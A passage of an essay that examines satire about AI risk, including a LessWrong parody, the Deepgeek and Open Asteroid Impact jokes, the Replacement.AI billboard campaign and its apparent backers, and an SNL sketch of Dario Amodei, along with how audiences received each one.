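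One commenter, Portia, wrote that "there is something to this parody" and objected to reasoning in which the most horrifying scenario always takes priority, however improbable it is and however much we would have to destroy to prevent it. Portia took extinction by AI seriously but preferred measures that also do some good straight away. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky, who thinks the catastrophe is very likely, than against people who put the risk at one in a million and still want to stop everything.

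Most of the popular comments continued the joke. The highest-rated one pointed out the loophole that people would still be free to *imagine* technology. Another commenter wanted to outlaw the pursuit of any goal, including going to the store for milk, and to enforce the ban with yo-mama jokes. Others proposed sterilising the planet or destroying the universe. Portia's comment scored 2 points, compared with 89 for the highest-rated one. LessWrong's readers clearly enjoyed the imitation of a familiar style, but joining in didn't commit them to any view of the argument.

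A few people answered in earnest, even though Barnett had signalled the parody with its date and with tags for humour and April Fools' Day. One accused Barnett of wanting "the regression of mankind" and recommended teaching people to use technology properly. Another brought up Poe's law, an internet maxim that readers can't tell a parody of an extreme view from the real thing unless the author signals it.

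### Doom with the banana bread

People who worry about AI also make fun of how they sound. An April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum announced Deepgeek, a chatbot trained on LessWrong comments and interviews with Yudkowsky to warn users of doom in every answer. A user who asks for a cookie recipe first gets an updated probability of extinction, and a banana bread recipe comes with a warning that it may speed up AI research. In an invented review, a mother says her eight-year-old asked Deepgeek for homework help and now builds bunkers instead of Lego.

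The post includes a mathematical proof that Deepgeek is safe. In the proof, *D* is the number of times a day Deepgeek mentions doom, and *H* is the chance of human extinction. As *D* grows without limit, users lose all motivation to build AGI, so *H* is proportional to 1/*D* and falls to about zero.

This exaggerates campaigners' real assumption that more warnings mean less danger. The argument fails at the step about motivation. If Landau-Taylor is right that the warnings inspired people to found AI companies, *H* might rise with *D*.

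The writer admits at the end of the post that DeepSeek's R1, a real language model, produced most of the text. One reader called it the best April Fools' post they had read that day. The writer concedes the critics' point about the tone of the warnings, but someone who laughs at the joke can still believe that the risk is 10 per cent.

### Mining the Earth with asteroids

Open Asteroid Impact is a website for an imaginary startup that wants to bring asteroids down to Earth and mine them. The founders insist their business is about safety, because if they don't send asteroids to Earth as fast as possible, someone less responsible will.

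Its author, Linch, worked almost full-time as a grantmaker for AI safety and biosecurity when the site went up on April Fools' Day 2024. The idea began as a fake job to talk about at parties, where a real answer might attract people who wanted a grant. In an account written a year later, Linch explains what most of the jokes are about:

- The company used to share its software and now rents its machines to whoever can pay, "For safety". This mocks companies that give safety as the reason for decisions that make them money.
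- "Precision microtargeting" means landing an asteroid on roughly the right continent. Linch's point is that alignment is mostly about preventing mass death, not about settling fine questions of moral philosophy.
- No asteroid redirected by humans has ever killed anyone. That is true, and so is the observation that today's AI has not wiped out humanity, but neither is much comfort about what comes next.

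The satire attacks the belief that careful people should build a dangerous technology before careless people do, which Dario Amodei and others use to justify their companies. Applied to asteroids, this belief sounds mad from the first sentence because everybody already knows that a large asteroid would be deadly. Linch thinks that is why the analogy appealed to people. As an argument, though, it assumes that AI is similarly dangerous, which sceptics dispute.

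Barnett wrote the site's section on independent safety evaluators. After April Fools' Day, he published a critique arguing that the analogy doesn't hold, which Linch welcomed.

The satire is harder to answer for an executive who accepts the danger. Linch doesn't need to convince Amodei, for example, that the asteroid might hit something. Amodei would have to show that his company makes the impact less likely, which is a fair demand. He could also say that AI offers far greater benefits than a supply of metal, and that the site leaves them out.

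The launch post on Twitter drew more than 100,000 views and 800 likes. Yudkowsky called the site "the best I've ever seen of whatever this is". About a hundred real people, including Nate Soares, signed its open letter, which imitates the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. An Anthropic researcher told Linch it was the only April Fools' joke he had ever liked, and Linch couldn't tell whether this was a compliment. A manager at the European Space Agency sent fan mail.

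These are good signs for an in-joke, but they come from the author's own account, and nobody had remembered to turn on the site's traffic counter. Linch had vaguely hoped for much wider fame, which never came. Some jokes required more knowledge than even the intended audience had. One section copied Anthropic's announcement of its Claude 3 models almost word for word, but almost nobody noticed, so it seemed less funny than the rest.

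At one party, several people sincerely congratulated Linch on the startup, and an investor asked for contact details. They had presumably heard stranger pitches.

Early in the account, Linch says it is unclear whether satire persuades anyone, but near the end says it works because it "jolts people out of their entrenched narratives". The evidence supports the earlier remark, since most of the satire's known admirers already worked on AI or worried about it. Linch concludes that the field needs clear public explanations more than it needs further clever in-jokes.

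### Billboards for a company that doesn't exist

Replacement.AI's billboards reached people who had never heard of AI alignment. According to SFist (2025), one appeared in Times Square in late September 2025, and others followed in San Francisco. One showed robot arms reaching from under a child's bed and advertised an AI that does your daughter's homework, reads her bedtime stories, "romances her" and "deepfakes her", with the assurance that all of this is legal. Another thanked artists for generously donating their life's work, "uncompensated lmao".

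The Replacement.AI website calls humans "stupid", "smelly" and "squishy", and says they are no longer necessary. It advertises a children's chatbot named HUMBERT, after the narrator of *Lolita*. Hoodline's *Castro Reels as 'Replacement.AI' Billboards Declare Humans 'No Longer Necessary'* (2025) quotes the product page as promising to keep children engaged, "even triggering delusion or psychosis". The site includes a real remark by Sam Altman among its invented slogans. He said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

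The satirical billboard's makers exaggerate the AI industry's ambition to do everything people do, but they didn't have to exaggerate much, because a real startup, Artisan, had already put up billboards that said "Stop Hiring Humans". Landymore writes in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* that the joke is only slightly more outrageous than such advertisements, and that many Reddit users missed it. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* also describes a Reddit discussion in which people took the billboard seriously, until somebody complained that nobody could recognise satire any more.

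This confusion may not matter to the satire's makers, since somebody who believes that HUMBERT exists will be at least as angry with AI companies as somebody who gets the joke. But the person who was fooled is angry about a product nobody sells, and may feel tricked on finding out.

Visitors who keep clicking eventually reach a form that sends a letter to their political representatives. The ready-made text, which a user posted in the Hacker News discussion *Replacement.ai* (2025), calls for strong federal rules on advanced AI and asks Congress not to block state laws. It lists the manipulation of children, bioweapons, deepfakes and mass unemployment as dangers but doesn't mention extinction.

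That is sensible campaigning, since extinction was the weakest theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and AI's effect on human relationships. It is not known whether the makers of Replacement.AI had read any such research.

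The form disappointed some people who had liked the joke. One Hacker News user had shared the site on LinkedIn but deleted the post after finding the form, because he didn't want "some little team to try to control things". Gazetteer SF's reporter was "kind of let down" that such an elaborate production led to an auto-filled letter. Another Hacker News user had called the site "'A Modest Proposal' for the AI age", but Jonathan Swift's essay, which suggested that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, had no petition attached.

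The billboards started a 233-comment discussion about AI on Hacker News, but most of it could have taken place without them. Much of it was about whether it is bad for robots to take people's jobs. Users argued at some length about whether a robot might be a better husband, and also about the Luddites and the economics of *Star Trek*.

The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers* treats the campaign as an apparent warning about far-off superintelligence and responds that the real risks are "already here and far less abstract". This repeats the complaint that such warnings distract from present harms, but the campaign is an odd target because its billboards were about deepfakes and unpaid artists.

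### Who was behind the billboards

When the television station KRON4 contacted Replacement.AI, a man who called himself Chase Hardin replied. He claimed to be the company's humble unpaid intern and said that "the punchline is obviously on humanity". The Future of Life Institute has a communications director of the same name. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the institute was behind the campaign, because it wants stricter AI laws and so had an obvious reason to pay for it. No confirmation from the institute has turned up.

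In late December, Hoodline still described who had paid for the billboards as an open question. Its article, which is labeled as AI-assisted, also said the billboards had appeared "overnight", although SFist had reported on them about two months earlier.

The reported link angered people who already disliked the institute. In one social media discussion, a researcher who has clashed with it for years accused its people of using satire to pose as concerned citizens after long preaching that humanity must either build a good machine god or go extinct. Another participant found the institute's satire hard to trust, saying its serious statements also sound like satire.

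These critics objected to the jokes because they reject the broader view of AI held by the people behind them, not because they thought the jokes were inaccurate. They presumably agree that chatbots can harm children and that companies used artists' work without paying. The discussion was small and its participants had made up their minds long before, so it doesn't show how passers-by in Times Square would have reacted to learning who might have paid, though it does suggest why the makers preferred to stay anonymous.

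### Gollum runs an AI company

On 26 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei had called for a slowdown, *Saturday Night Live* parodied him on its mock news programme, Weekend Update. TecnoAndroid's *Saturday Night Live, Dario Amodei in versione Gollum sull’IA* describes Jane Wickline playing him in an impressive wig, stammering and never quite finishing his answers. Her Amodei sometimes argued with his dark side, like Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*.

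Wickline's Amodei explains that AI isn't a weapon but a tool for building weapons. He assures viewers that the industry's leaders all agree that they don't approve of what they are doing, and he urges the public to urge him to stop. The parody exaggerates the belief that a company can't slow down unless somebody makes it. The real Amodei might object that he had just proposed laws and agreements to make companies slow down. But the joke is close to the truth, because his own company had committed only to letting in outside evaluators.

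In the neatest line, he is asked whether AI will cure cancer and answers that there is about a 10 per cent chance that in ten years cancer will no longer be a problem for anyone.

It takes a moment to realise that Wickline's line means everyone would be dead. The line needs almost no exaggeration, whereas Barnett had to extend Yudkowsky's argument to hand axes to make it funny. Evan Hubinger, who works for Amodei, had given much the same odds of extinction earlier that month. Sceptics can laugh at a company that promises both a cure and a catastrophe, and believers can accept the line as a fair statement of the odds.

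Journalists disagreed about what the sketch meant. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live amid rising concern*, took it as a sign that worries about AI had entered the mainstream. Strange (2026), in *SNL Roasts Anthropic’s Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler*, wrote the same day that the public had stopped believing "AI doom marketing", if the sketch was any indication.

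Strange's own description of the sketch makes that reading hard to accept. In it, Amodei begs the public to stop the AI he is building, until his evil inner voice interrupts and tells him to lie, so the warning is the honest part. A viewer who believed the sketch would be more afraid of Amodei's product and would also trust him less.
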